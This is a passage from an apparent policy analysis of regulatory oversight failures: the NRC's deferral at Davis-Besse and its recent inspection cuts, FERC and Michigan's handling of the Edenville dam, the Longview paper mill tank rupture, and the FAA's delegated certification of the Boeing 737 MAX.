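The NRC estimated that the suspected cracks added about 0.000054 a year, or 1 in 18,500, to the plant's risk of core damage. The normal risk was between 0.00004 and 0.000066 a year, so the cracks roughly doubled it. Under the borrowed guidance, the NRC would not normally approve a change that added 0.00001 or more, and its estimate was over five times that.

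The NRC could reply that the plant would run for only seven extra weeks, not a year. Its written assessment put the added chance of core damage over that period at 1 in 200,000, although scaling the yearly risk to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000. Even the lower risk was ten times what its guidance suggested for relaxing a plant's operating limits. NRC officials later told GAO that they had used a different number, but GAO found nothing in the records to support this. The officials also said that they had temporarily allowed much higher risks at other plants.

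Three engineering professors who advised GAO thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion of the head and leaks from lengthwise cracks. The NRC also had not calculated the margin of error, which the professors expected to be so wide that the estimate would be of doubtful value. It is unclear how much the estimate affected the decision, since some officials relied on it and at least one ignored it.

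### The NRC's defence

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied to the Inspector General on behalf of all five commissioners. He called the criticism unfair and denied that cost had driven the decision. He wrote that the staff had let the plant continue only after the relevant experts agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. The second vote was unanimous, but he did not mention that three people had favoured the shutdown order in the first.

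The two sides disagreed less about cost than Meserve's letter suggests. George Mulley of the Inspector General's office told ENR, a construction magazine, that he stood by the report but that it did not say the staff had given cost too much weight or sacrificed public safety. GAO could not confirm or refute the finding about cost because the NRC had not documented its deliberations. The evidence therefore shows that the NRC deferred to FirstEnergy, but it is far from proving regulatory capture.

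Meserve argued more convincingly that the bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about the cracks. However, a correct prediction does not show that FirstEnergy had justified the delay. One NRC official told GAO that the company's measures were "window dressing", because a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The staff valued the promise of a dedicated operator, but FirstEnergy had meant an operator who would also have other duties. Meserve replied that the NRC had quickly cleared up this misunderstanding and that it had not affected the risk assessment.

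He also dismissed as "Monday-morning quarterbacking" any criticism based on the corrosion, which nobody at the NRC knew about in November 2001. This is a reasonable defence of the staff who voted, but a weaker one of the agency. NRC staff had recognised in an internal memo of December 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, although they judged that the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the structure. The plant's licence also prohibited any leak from this part of the reactor, and the staff who voted thought a leak was likely.

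Meserve accepted that the staff should have recorded the reasons for their decision sooner. In December 2001 they had promised FirstEnergy a written explanation, which they sent a year later. But the NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to develop specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, saying it already had enough guidance. It also rejected a proposal to look for early signs of declining safety in how an owner ran its plant, because it thought this would bring it too close to managing the plant itself.

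### FirstEnergy's statements and the penalties

Separately, FirstEnergy had misinformed the NRC. Federal rules require owners to give the NRC complete and accurate information, and FirstEnergy's case for delay depended on its account of earlier inspections. Those inspections had been poor. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream that in 1998 acid crystals had covered the head so thickly that workers could not see the metal. Workers also had to inspect and clean the head through five-by-seven-inch openings. FirstEnergy had postponed changes that would have improved their view for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost.

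FirstEnergy's false account of the state of the head helped to hide the corrosion. If the company had described it honestly, the NRC staff would have had evidence of a second and more urgent danger when they considered the February date. But the false account does not explain the NRC's deference. The staff let the plant run even though they had found the photographs inadequate, believed that it was probably leaking and had an order ready.

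In 2005 the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, then the largest in its history. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million in return for deferred criminal prosecution. It acknowledged that the Justice Department could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor. Juries convicted both employees, who received probation, and acquitted the contractor.

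GAO estimated that the shutdown cost about $640 million, roughly 19 times the fine and the settlement combined. FirstEnergy had to replace the head, buy electricity from elsewhere and convince the NRC that it had improved its management before the plant could restart in March 2004. A company that foresaw this expense would have inspected the nozzles early, but the expense could not deter managers who did not expect the head to fail.

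### Fewer inspections since 2025

The NRC is now reducing its routine inspections. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The following month he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, announced her resignation in July, saying she wanted to focus on her family. Kaufman (2025), in *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator*, quotes a nuclear consultant who believed she had left because the NRC was losing its independence. The commission was back to five members by March 2026, with Ho Nieh as chairman.

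On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for changes to routine inspection. Combined with changes from 2025 and changes to security inspections, these cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's staff paper called this the most substantial change since the Reactor Oversight Process began. In April the commissioners approved a security programme that uses about half the previous resources. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant owners will take over running security drills by 2028, while the NRC observes.

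Some of the changes affect the kinds of inspection that mattered at Davis-Besse. A team of two people, instead of four, will now visit every three years to check how owners find and correct their own problems. Obadina and Siwy set out this arrangement for NRC staff in *Inspection Procedure Changes*. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's programme for correcting problems had failed to stop the leaks from recurring. Under guidance in force since 18 May, inspectors also need not report every shortfall in a plant's performance as a finding, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

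The NRC argues in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* that American plants have become safer since 2000 and need less routine checking. The law firm Morgan Lewis says in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that the discontinued inspections had found few problems. Resident inspectors will stay at every plant, but they will also help with engineering inspections. Nieh told the NRC's annual conference that independence does not mean isolation and that the NRC has to work with the rest of the government, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

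Opponents think the NRC is leaving too much to the owners. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compares the changes to Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where the operator's self-inspections overlooked safety problems. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) also quotes an NRC employee who said government inspectors had made significant findings that plants had missed. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.

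The small number of problems found is weak evidence for cutting inspections. Davis-Besse had green grades while acid was dissolving its reactor head, and in 2000 the NRC had dropped its procedure for checking boric acid programmes because inspectors rarely used it. But more inspection hours would not have been enough, since the resident inspectors had seen the rust and misunderstood it. The commissioners have now ordered refresher training for regional inspectors, and for resident inspectors where needed, which addresses that weakness more directly. Narrower reporting could make it worse, because a specialist at headquarters can't recognise a warning sign that an inspector has left out of a report.

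The NRC is also reducing the role of its independent committee of safety experts. Under a rule published in November 2026, the NRC would no longer have to send licence renewal applications for ageing plants to the committee. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The commissioners could still ask the committee to review a particular plant.

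## Known defects at the Edenville dam and the Longview mill

The NRC had an order ready to close Davis-Besse but chose not to issue it. The federal regulator of the Edenville dam in Michigan went further and revoked the owner's licence in 2018, after asking for larger spillways for nearly twenty years. The dam still held back a lake, and it collapsed 20 months later. At a paper mill in Longview, Washington, regulators made no decision about a chemical tank that a report had found unfit for use. The company had the report but apparently had no duty to show it to the state. The tank burst in May 2026 and killed 11 workers.

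### The Edenville spillways

The Edenville dam was built in the 1920s where the Tittabawassee and Tobacco rivers meet. Its earth embankments ran for more than a mile and held back Wixom Lake, which had houses and docks along its shores. Because the dam generated electricity, its private owner needed a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which inspects the dams it licenses and can order owners to strengthen them.

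FERC was worried about the spillways, the gated openings that let floodwater past a dam. If they are too small, the lake can rise until water runs over the earth embankment and washes it away. FERC wanted the dam to withstand the probable maximum flood, the flood that the worst plausible combination of rain, snowmelt and wet ground could produce. The spillways could pass only about half of that flood.

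FERC licensed the Edenville dam in 1998 and soon began pressing for more spillway capacity. Boyce Hydro, a small company that owned four dams in the area, later took over the dam. Boyce repeatedly missed deadlines and said it could not afford the work. In 2017 FERC ordered it to stop generating electricity at Edenville. On 10 September 2018 FERC revoked the licence, citing the spillways and several other breaches.

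### Why revocation left the danger in place

Revoking a licence, the most severe enforcement measure, protects the public when the licence covers the dangerous activity. A drug company that loses its approval, for example, has to stop selling the drug. Boyce's licence, however, was for generating power. Losing it idled the turbines, but the embankment still held back the lake and was just as vulnerable to a flood.

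Revocation also made a repair less likely. Boyce lost its income from selling Edenville's electricity, which was the obvious source of money for new spillways. FERC lost its authority over the dam, because that authority came with the licence, and it could no longer put pressure on Boyce by threatening revocation.

While the licence lasted, FERC had other options. Federal law lets it impose daily fines and ask a court to enforce its orders. It could also have ordered Boyce to keep the lake low, as it did at Boyce's remaining dams after the collapse. People with docks on Wixom Lake would have strongly objected, but a low lake leaves room for floodwater, and the owner does not have to raise money for construction first.

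FERC could hardly let an owner ignore it forever, though, and Michigan's own dam safety programme took over regulation of the dam as soon as the federal licence ended. Whether the public was safer therefore depended on what the state did next.

### The state's inspection and the collapse

The state's dam safety unit had two inspectors and a supervisor for about a thousand dams. One of them visited Edenville on 4 October 2018, less than a month after the revocation, and reported that the dam was in fair structural condition. The inspection was visual, so it could reveal cracks, seepage or a slumping bank, but not how loosely the builders had packed the soil inside the embankment some ninety years earlier.

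Michigan also had a less demanding flood standard. It required a dam like Edenville to pass half of the probable maximum flood, roughly what FERC believed the spillways could already pass. The defect for which FERC had revoked Boyce's licence was therefore close to acceptable under state law, and the state needed a more exact calculation before it could order a repair. The dam failed before the state had determined whether the spillways met its standard.

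In April 2020 the state sued Boyce for lowering Wixom Lake without permission and killing large numbers of freshwater mussels, not over the dam's defects. Boyce said it had lowered the lake for safety. A low lake was good for the dam but bad for the wildlife, and the same state department was responsible for both.

On 19 May 2020, after two days of heavy rain, the lake behind the Edenville dam reached a record height and a section of the embankment gave way. A resident filmed the slope sliding outwards within seconds, although the water had not reached the top. The flood then overwhelmed the Sanford dam downstream. About 10,000 people had to leave their homes, but nobody died.

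The Independent Forensic Team, a group of engineers who investigated the Edenville collapse, concluded in its 2022 final report that static liquefaction caused it. In loose, wet sand, water fills the gaps between the grains. If something disturbs the grains, they settle closer together and squeeze the water. When the water cannot escape quickly enough, it takes on the load the grains had carried, and the sand flows like a liquid. Engineers call liquefaction static when something other than an earthquake triggers it, in this case the rising lake.

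FERC had spent nearly two decades on a different defect. It feared that water would go over the embankment, but the embankment failed before that could happen. The larger spillways FERC demanded might well have prevented this failure too, by releasing more water and keeping the lake lower. But strengthening only the top of the embankment against overflowing water would not have fixed the loose sand. To find the sand, someone would have had to suspect a problem at that spot and then drill and test there.

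Boyce filed for bankruptcy within three months of the collapse. In 2021 FERC fined it $15 million for disobeying safety orders at its other dams, and in 2023 a federal judge ordered Lee Mueller, who controlled the company, to pay Michigan about $120 million. These are large sums for the owner of a few small dams, and they may not all be collected. Residents also sued the state, arguing that its handling of the dam and the lake's level amounted to taking their property without compensation. In 2023 the Michigan Court of Appeals allowed these claims to proceed.

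### The tank at Longview

The Longview mill cooks wood chips in white liquor, a hot caustic solution that breaks them down into pulp. Nippon Dynawave Packaging, part of the Japanese group Nippon Paper, bought the mill in 2016. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026) describes G Tank, the tank that burst. It was built of steel plates in 1987, could hold 1.2 million gallons and had no barrier around it to contain a spill. It stood in a courtyard beside maintenance shops and break rooms. A former engineer told the board that the previous owner had put it there because "that was the available area".

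White liquor corrodes steel, and the mill's owners had repaired G Tank five times between 1999 and 2017. In July 2025 a contractor working for Nippon Dynawave measured the walls from outside with ultrasound and found that much of the lower part was thinner than the minimum safe thickness. The contractor reported that the tank was "not fit for continued service" without repairs and that both the likelihood and the consequences of failure were high. It recommended inspecting the tank from inside and repairing three of the wall's five rings of plates.

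Nippon Dynawave could also have made the tank safer by putting less in it. In a cylindrical tank, the stress that pulls the wall apart is roughly

stress = P × r / t

where P is the pressure of the liquid at that depth, r the radius of the tank and t the thickness of the wall. Suppose that corrosion has removed a third of the thickness at some point. The stress there is then one and a half times what it was. Lowering the liquid above that point by a third brings the stress back to its old value. Real corrosion is uneven, so engineers need a more careful calculation, but the American Petroleum Institute's standard for inspecting tanks explains how to set a lower limit. FOX 13 Seattle's *Longview, WA paper mill slapped with record $10M fine in fatal spill* reports that Nippon Dynawave had included this standard in its own procedures.

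The company did not lower the limit. It had the contractor measure the walls from outside again in October 2025 and February 2026, with similar results, and ran the tank normally in between. According to KIRO 7's *Those days are done* (2026), state investigators found that the company had kept the tank at least 60 per cent full from August until the rupture. Emails and other internal documents show that officials discussed repairing the tank, lowering its level or taking it out of service, but did none of these.

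Concern about the walls may go back further. Infobae's *Multan por más de USD 10 millones a Nippon Dynawave* (2026) cites a Seattle Times report on an internal email from 20 months before the rupture, which would be about September 2024. The email said that thin walls needed repair but made the work conditional on budget and production. If that account is right, the contractor's report confirmed a problem that the company had already put off fixing.

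Early on 26 May 2026 a fault elsewhere in the mill forced operators to stop drawing white liquor from G Tank. More kept flowing in, and by 6.22 a.m. the tank was about 90 per cent full. Maintenance workers arrived around 7 for their morning meetings. At 7.09 the tank burst and released about 900,000 gallons at roughly 200°F. The liquid killed all eight workers in one maintenance shop, two in another and one in the courtyard. The company's radio call for medical help did not mention white liquor. A volunteer responder mistook a pool of it for water, waded in and was seriously burned.

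### What state inspectors had looked at

Washington's Department of Labor and Industries (L&I), which enforces workplace safety in the state, completed six inspections at the Longview mill between 2018 and 2025 (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2026). They dealt with matters such as a broken leg, a severed finger, a press that workers had entered without locking it off, and missing face masks during the pandemic. The fines totaled $4,100. The Associated Press reports almost $7,000, which matches the department's figures only if it includes a $2,890 fine from August 2026, after the rupture.

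The state's Department of Ecology, which regulates pollution, had also sent the company 54 violation notices since 2016 and fined it $41,500 for eight serious breaches, according to ABC News' *Records reveal safety complaints, poor maintenance* (2026), an Associated Press story. Ramadan's *After tank implosion, WA expands scrutiny to other paper mills* cites state environmental records showing that a valve on G Tank began leaking in late 2023 and that the mill delayed its repair for at least ten months. The valve helped to keep pressure from building up in the tank. But the records gave only a limited view of the tank's condition, and a leaking valve does not show whether a tank's wall is thin.

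After a worker complained in March that a tank of ammonia solution at the mill might explode, L&I planned to send an inspector on 26 May, the day G Tank burst, to interview employees about the ammonia tank's broken valve. The visit would probably not have saved anyone, since it concerned a different tank and G Tank burst just after the working day began.

The ammonia complaint also shows how narrow the rules were. The Spokesman-Review's *Before chemical spill, WA reviewed different Nippon tank that could explode* reports that the company told L&I that the state's rules for highly hazardous chemicals did not apply to the tank, because its solution was well below the threshold of 44 per cent ammonia. In KIRO 7's *White liquor tanks that imploded at Longview plant not inspected*, Marissa Baker, an occupational health researcher at the University of Washington, says that white liquor is very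 dangerous but does not usually meet federal thresholds for extra regulation either. She says the state might have required inspections if the white liquor tank had been underground.

No state agency was responsible for inspecting tanks like this one, so owners had to look after them themselves. L&I spokesman Matt Ross said after the rupture that the department could enforce safety rules but had no legal power to check whether such tanks were sound, according to KIRO 7's *Longview leaders react to no regulatory inspections of white liquor tanks*.

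Still, Washington employers must assess the hazards at their sites, including those from storage tanks, and L&I can check whether they do. In July 2026 it opened inspections at the state's two other mills that use white liquor. The Spokesman-Review's *State to inspect WA white liquor mills after Nippon chemical spill* reports that investigators would review the mills' records of tank inspections, tests and unfinished repairs. L&I could probably have asked Nippon Dynawave for the same kinds of records a year earlier, but nobody had given it a reason to.

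### Whether the company had to send the report to anyone

Nippon Dynawave seems to have had no duty to send the July 2025 report to a public authority. Neither the Chemical Safety Board nor L&I has pointed to a rule requiring this. FOX 13 Seattle divides all 75 of L&I's citations into three groups: keeping G Tank in service, neglecting the inspection and repair of tanks, and preparing badly for an emergency. None is for withholding the report. This evidence is indirect, but L&I examined more than 40,000 documents and had good reason to cite the company for such a breach if one existed.

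The law treated boilers and pressurised tanks at the same mill differently. L&I oversees 303 of them there, and certified inspectors generally examine each one every two years. Most of these inspectors work for private firms, and an insurance company did nearly all the inspections at Longview, but inspectors must send their reports to L&I, which reviews the data. G Tank was not pressurised, so it fell outside this scheme. A private contractor found that the tank was dangerously thin but reported this only to the customer.

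If L&I had received the report, it could probably have acted on it. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *L&I halted production at battery manufacturer* describes an earlier case in which its inspectors found workers at a battery factory still breathing lead dust after a warning, and ordered the company to stop work in the area at once. L&I says it rarely does this but can when a risk is immediate. A tank of hot caustic liquid that a specialist has declared unfit, next to rooms where people work, looks like a strong case for such an order. L&I would still have had to decide that the danger was immediate, and as the NRC's staff found with Davis-Besse, a regulator can struggle to explain why a slowly worsening defect has just become intolerable.

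If companies must report bad findings to the state, they may order fewer inspections or ask their contractors for milder wording. Nippon Dynawave chose to have G Tank measured three times in eight months, and it might have been slower to do so if each result had gone to L&I. The boiler scheme avoids much of this problem by requiring the inspection as well as the report, so owners cannot skip inspections to avoid bad findings.

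### The penalties and the company's reply

On 20 November 2026 the state announced penalties and costs of more than $10.1 million. L&I fined the company nearly $9.2 million, the largest workplace safety fine in the agency's history. Of its 75 citations, 43 were for what it called "egregious willful serious violations", one for each week that the company kept running the tank after receiving the first report. Another 20 were for failing to inspect the interiors of 14 tanks, including G Tank, or to fix known problems. The remaining 12 were for poor emergency planning and training. The Department of Ecology fined the company $296,500 for pollution and related breaches, and demanded $665,000 for the cost of the emergency response.

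L&I director Joel Sacks said that keeping the tank in use had contributed to the deaths and that his department would refer the case to prosecutors. KLOG's *Nippon Appealing State Penalties for May 26th Disaster* reports that the state attorney general's office was already investigating but had not announced a decision on charges.

The company plans to appeal. In WPXI's *Officials*, another Associated Press story, it says that the words "egregious and willful" leave out important facts and context about what it did before the rupture, though it has not said publicly what these are. It also says nobody has yet established the root cause. The company's president, Matt Peerboom, told employees that he was "disappointed" with the Chemical Safety Board's findings when the board published them in August, according to OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure*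 (2026).

The company is right that the root cause is still formally open. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but cannot impose fines, is still examining the tank and has not said why it failed. L&I has concluded that the pressure of the liquid exceeded the strength of the thinning walls and that failure was inevitable. The board may still find that a bad weld or the unusual filling that night also contributed. But the main charge against the company is that it kept using the tank after its own contractor had called it unfit, which was reckless whether or not the thin wall fully explains the failure.

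The fine came too late to influence the decision it punishes. In the formula for when compliance pays, F was potentially large, but the chance that an inspector would examine the tank was close to zero. The company also had its own reasons to avoid a rupture. Its mill has been idle since May, and it has kept paying more than 500 workers. Baker argues that owners have a financial interest in keeping their tanks sound, but that some will neglect the tanks unless a regulator forces them to act. Nippon Dynawave did not repair the tank, even though it had that financial interest, the measurements and a written recommendation.

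### Knowledge without power, and power without knowledge

FERC had known about the problems with Edenville's spillways since the 1990s, so knowing more would not have solved its difficulty there. It needed a way to make a reluctant owner pay for the work or, failing that, to lower the lake, and it gave up its authority before either had happened. Michigan could have helped by adopting FERC's findings when it took over, instead of starting again with a weaker standard and a visual inspection. Before a regulator revokes a licence, it should make sure that someone else has the power, money and staff to deal with any defects the owner leaves behind.

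The gap at Longview would have been much cheaper to close. L&I already had officials who visited the mill, the power to stop dangerous work and a system for receiving private inspectors' reports on boilers. That system could easily have handled the contractor's three reports too. Sending them would have cost the company almost nothing, and they contained the one fact that L&I's inspectors could not have seen by walking past the tank.

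However, a reporting rule would not have revealed the loose sand at Edenville, because no owner or inspector had found it and firms can report only what they know. To find unknown dangers, the regulator has to require tests, and choosing which tests to require is much harder than asking for a report.

### New rules for tanks in Washington

State senator Jeff Wilson, who represents Longview, has proposed a law that would let L&I inspect and certify tanks at pulp and paper mills. *Longview senator plans bill to address fatal WA tank implosion* reports that L&I would write rules on operating standards, repairs and mandatory inspections, and could impose fines of up to $5,000 a day. Over the 43 weeks that Nippon Dynawave kept G Tank running, the maximum fine would have been about $1.5 million, far less than L&I has imposed under existing law, so the inspections would matter more than the fines.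 Sacks has said that more explicit rules may be helpful. Legislators will consider the bill in the session that begins in January 2027.

The mill may reopen before then. Nippon Dynawave plans to restart it in December 2026 and has been draining, inspecting and repairing its other tanks in cooperation with L&I. Ross told The Spokesman-Review (*Crews in Longview begin removing failed tank months after disaster*) that the company did not have to wait for the state's investigation to end before restarting, as long as it worked safely and preserved the evidence. L&I says it will watch closely to make sure the company fixes the hazards it has identified.

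## Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could ask for any document on the design of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, but it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Some of those employees had doubts about a piece of flight-control software, but these did not reach the FAA. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

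### Certificates and who issues them

An airliner needs approval at several stages. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate lets the manufacturer build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. A manufacturer that alters an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate. It must then show that the altered parts and any parts they affect meet the rules, but it does not have to show this again for the rest of the aircraft.

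The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and some parts of the MAX only had to meet that year's rules. The FAA also excused Boeing from fitting a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Such systems had been common in new designs since 1982, but the FAA accepted that adding one to the 737 would be impractical and expensive.

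The FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme lets a company set up a unit of its own employees to examine evidence and make findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA decides what to delegate and audits the unit. Members of Boeing's unit legally represent the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries, so they have a conflict of interest much like that of auditors chosen and paid by the firm they audit.

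The case for delegation is mostly practical. Certifying an airliner produces a huge number of documents, and many of the people who understand them work for the manufacturer. Most aviation authorities delegate for this reason, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had commissioned this review from a team of American and foreign aviation officials, who counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they covered five families of airliner. The FAA could not have taken back all the delegated work without hiring many more people.

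### How MCAS changed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the main wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

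Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed as it approached a stall, the point where the wing loses lift. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. MCAS could also activate repeatedly. One of the two managers, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told Congress that he had not known it could do so, or that it depended on a single sensor.

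Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to correct a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise the problem and three more to respond:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing judged that a pilot could overcome a movement of that size. But the four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, where the pilot knows which fault is coming. The review team found no study that supported it, and cited FAA and NASA research in which pilots took much longer. Boeing also had evidence from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and described the result as "catastrophic".

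The team also questioned Boeing's arithmetic. Boeing had classified one MCAS failure as hazardous, so its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions at the time. With that multiplier, a failure with a chance of 1 in 10,000 would pass:

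0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

Boeing took the 1 in 1,000 figure from guidance that, in the team's view, was meant for choosing flight tests, not for proving that a system was reliable enough. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed.

### What reached the FAA

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. Boeing had a financial motive to avoid additional training, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of older 737s train in a simulator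 before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the promise might have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The FAA at first retained review of the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated it to Boeing. Boeing scattered the description of MCAS across several documents and did not update the certification plans to cover the system's use at low speed. A table of possible failures still gave the old limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. Boeing also submitted its preliminary safety analysis too late for the FAA to influence the design.

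Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the information went to separate groups, and none of them had all of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that if the FAA's specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

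Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

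The FAA's representatives inside Boeing noticed some of the danger. In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016, a representative raised concerns after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot's corrections, but Boeing colleagues discounted those concerns. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about it, and the rules did not require Boeing to report it.

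In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also called for them to try to settle a problem inside the unit before involving the FAA's experts. A representative who discussed a technical question with an FAA engineer had to send the unit a summary of the conversation, whereas the coal-mine safety directors Braithwaite observed could speak to an inspector privately.

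### The months between the crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia with 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS more than 20 times. MCAS had also activated wrongly on the aircraft's previous flight, but a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain of that flight did not record this remedy in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

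On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a stabiliser that moves by itself, but it let the MAX keep flying. In early December its staff completed a risk analysis using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. They estimated that, without a correction to MCAS, about 15 more fatal crashes would occur over the life of the fleet. The public learned of this estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

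Fifteen crashes over several decades is about one every two or three years, which is extraordinarily high for a modern airliner. But the estimate assumed a future fleet of thousands, and airlines had fewer than 400 MAXs at the time. On 27 November a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots that the software fix might take about six weeks. By those figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was small. The NRC had reasoned in a similar way when it let Davis-Besse run for seven extra weeks, and the reasoning depended on the estimate being accurate. Lion Air's aircraft had crashed only 17 months after the MAX entered service, when airlines had about 250 of them. One crash is weak evidence of a rate, but it was a reason to doubt that most of the danger was in the distant future.

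House investigators later asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, about facts the agency had learned after the Lion Air crash. These were MCAS's dependence on one sensor, its redesign, the lack of a risk assessment for the redesign, and a warning light that did not work on most MAXs. The light was meant to tell pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed. Boeing had known about the fault since August 2017 but had not told the FAA or the airlines. Bahrami answered that he had not seen these facts as serious warning signs, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, likewise said that pilots trained for a runaway stabiliser and knew the procedure well.

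By 17 December 2018 the FAA also knew that Boeing had done little to test that assumption. Boeing told the agency that its engineers had identified the danger of a false sensor reading but had left it out of their failure analysis. Boeing had also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. The company maintained that it had broken no rule, and both it and the FAA treated the certification as compliant.

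The FAA therefore knew of the fault and deferred to Boeing while the company prepared a correction. In the FAA's defence, Boeing had still not disclosed the ten-second simulator result. But FAA research had shown that pilots can be slow to recognise a malfunction, and Lion Air's captain had failed to save the aircraft despite more than 5,000 hours on 737s. His crew had not known that MCAS existed, so the FAA could hope that pilots who knew about it would do better.

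On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed all 157 people on board. The crew had cut power to the stabiliser, as the FAA's instructions advised, but could not move it far enough by hand and turned the power back on. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

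### Whether delegation was at fault

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged and supervises it properly. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The team suspected that a shortage of experienced engineers had contributed, and recommended a review of staffing. It also believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer.

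The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, went further, calling the delegation excessive and saying that it created inherent conflicts of interest. On this view, more FAA engineers would help, but the people closest to the design would still depend on Boeing for their careers. The silence of Boeing's representatives supports this view, although in some cases their silence broke no rule. A duty to disclose might have led even employees who feared for their jobs to report the simulator result.

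The House staff also blamed regulatory capture. They cited cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists at Boeing's request, and a draft internal survey in which 43 per cent of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry. Most accusations of capture rest on weaker evidence. But one clear example of managers siding with Boeing concerned lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the case for capture is weaker for MCAS, because the FAA's specialists did not have the facts they needed to object.

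A February 2021 report by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Inspector General attributed this to poor communication and to guidance that did not adequately cover new technology in old aircraft models. The Inspector General also doubted that the FAA could spot the next serious danger in work it had delegated to Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

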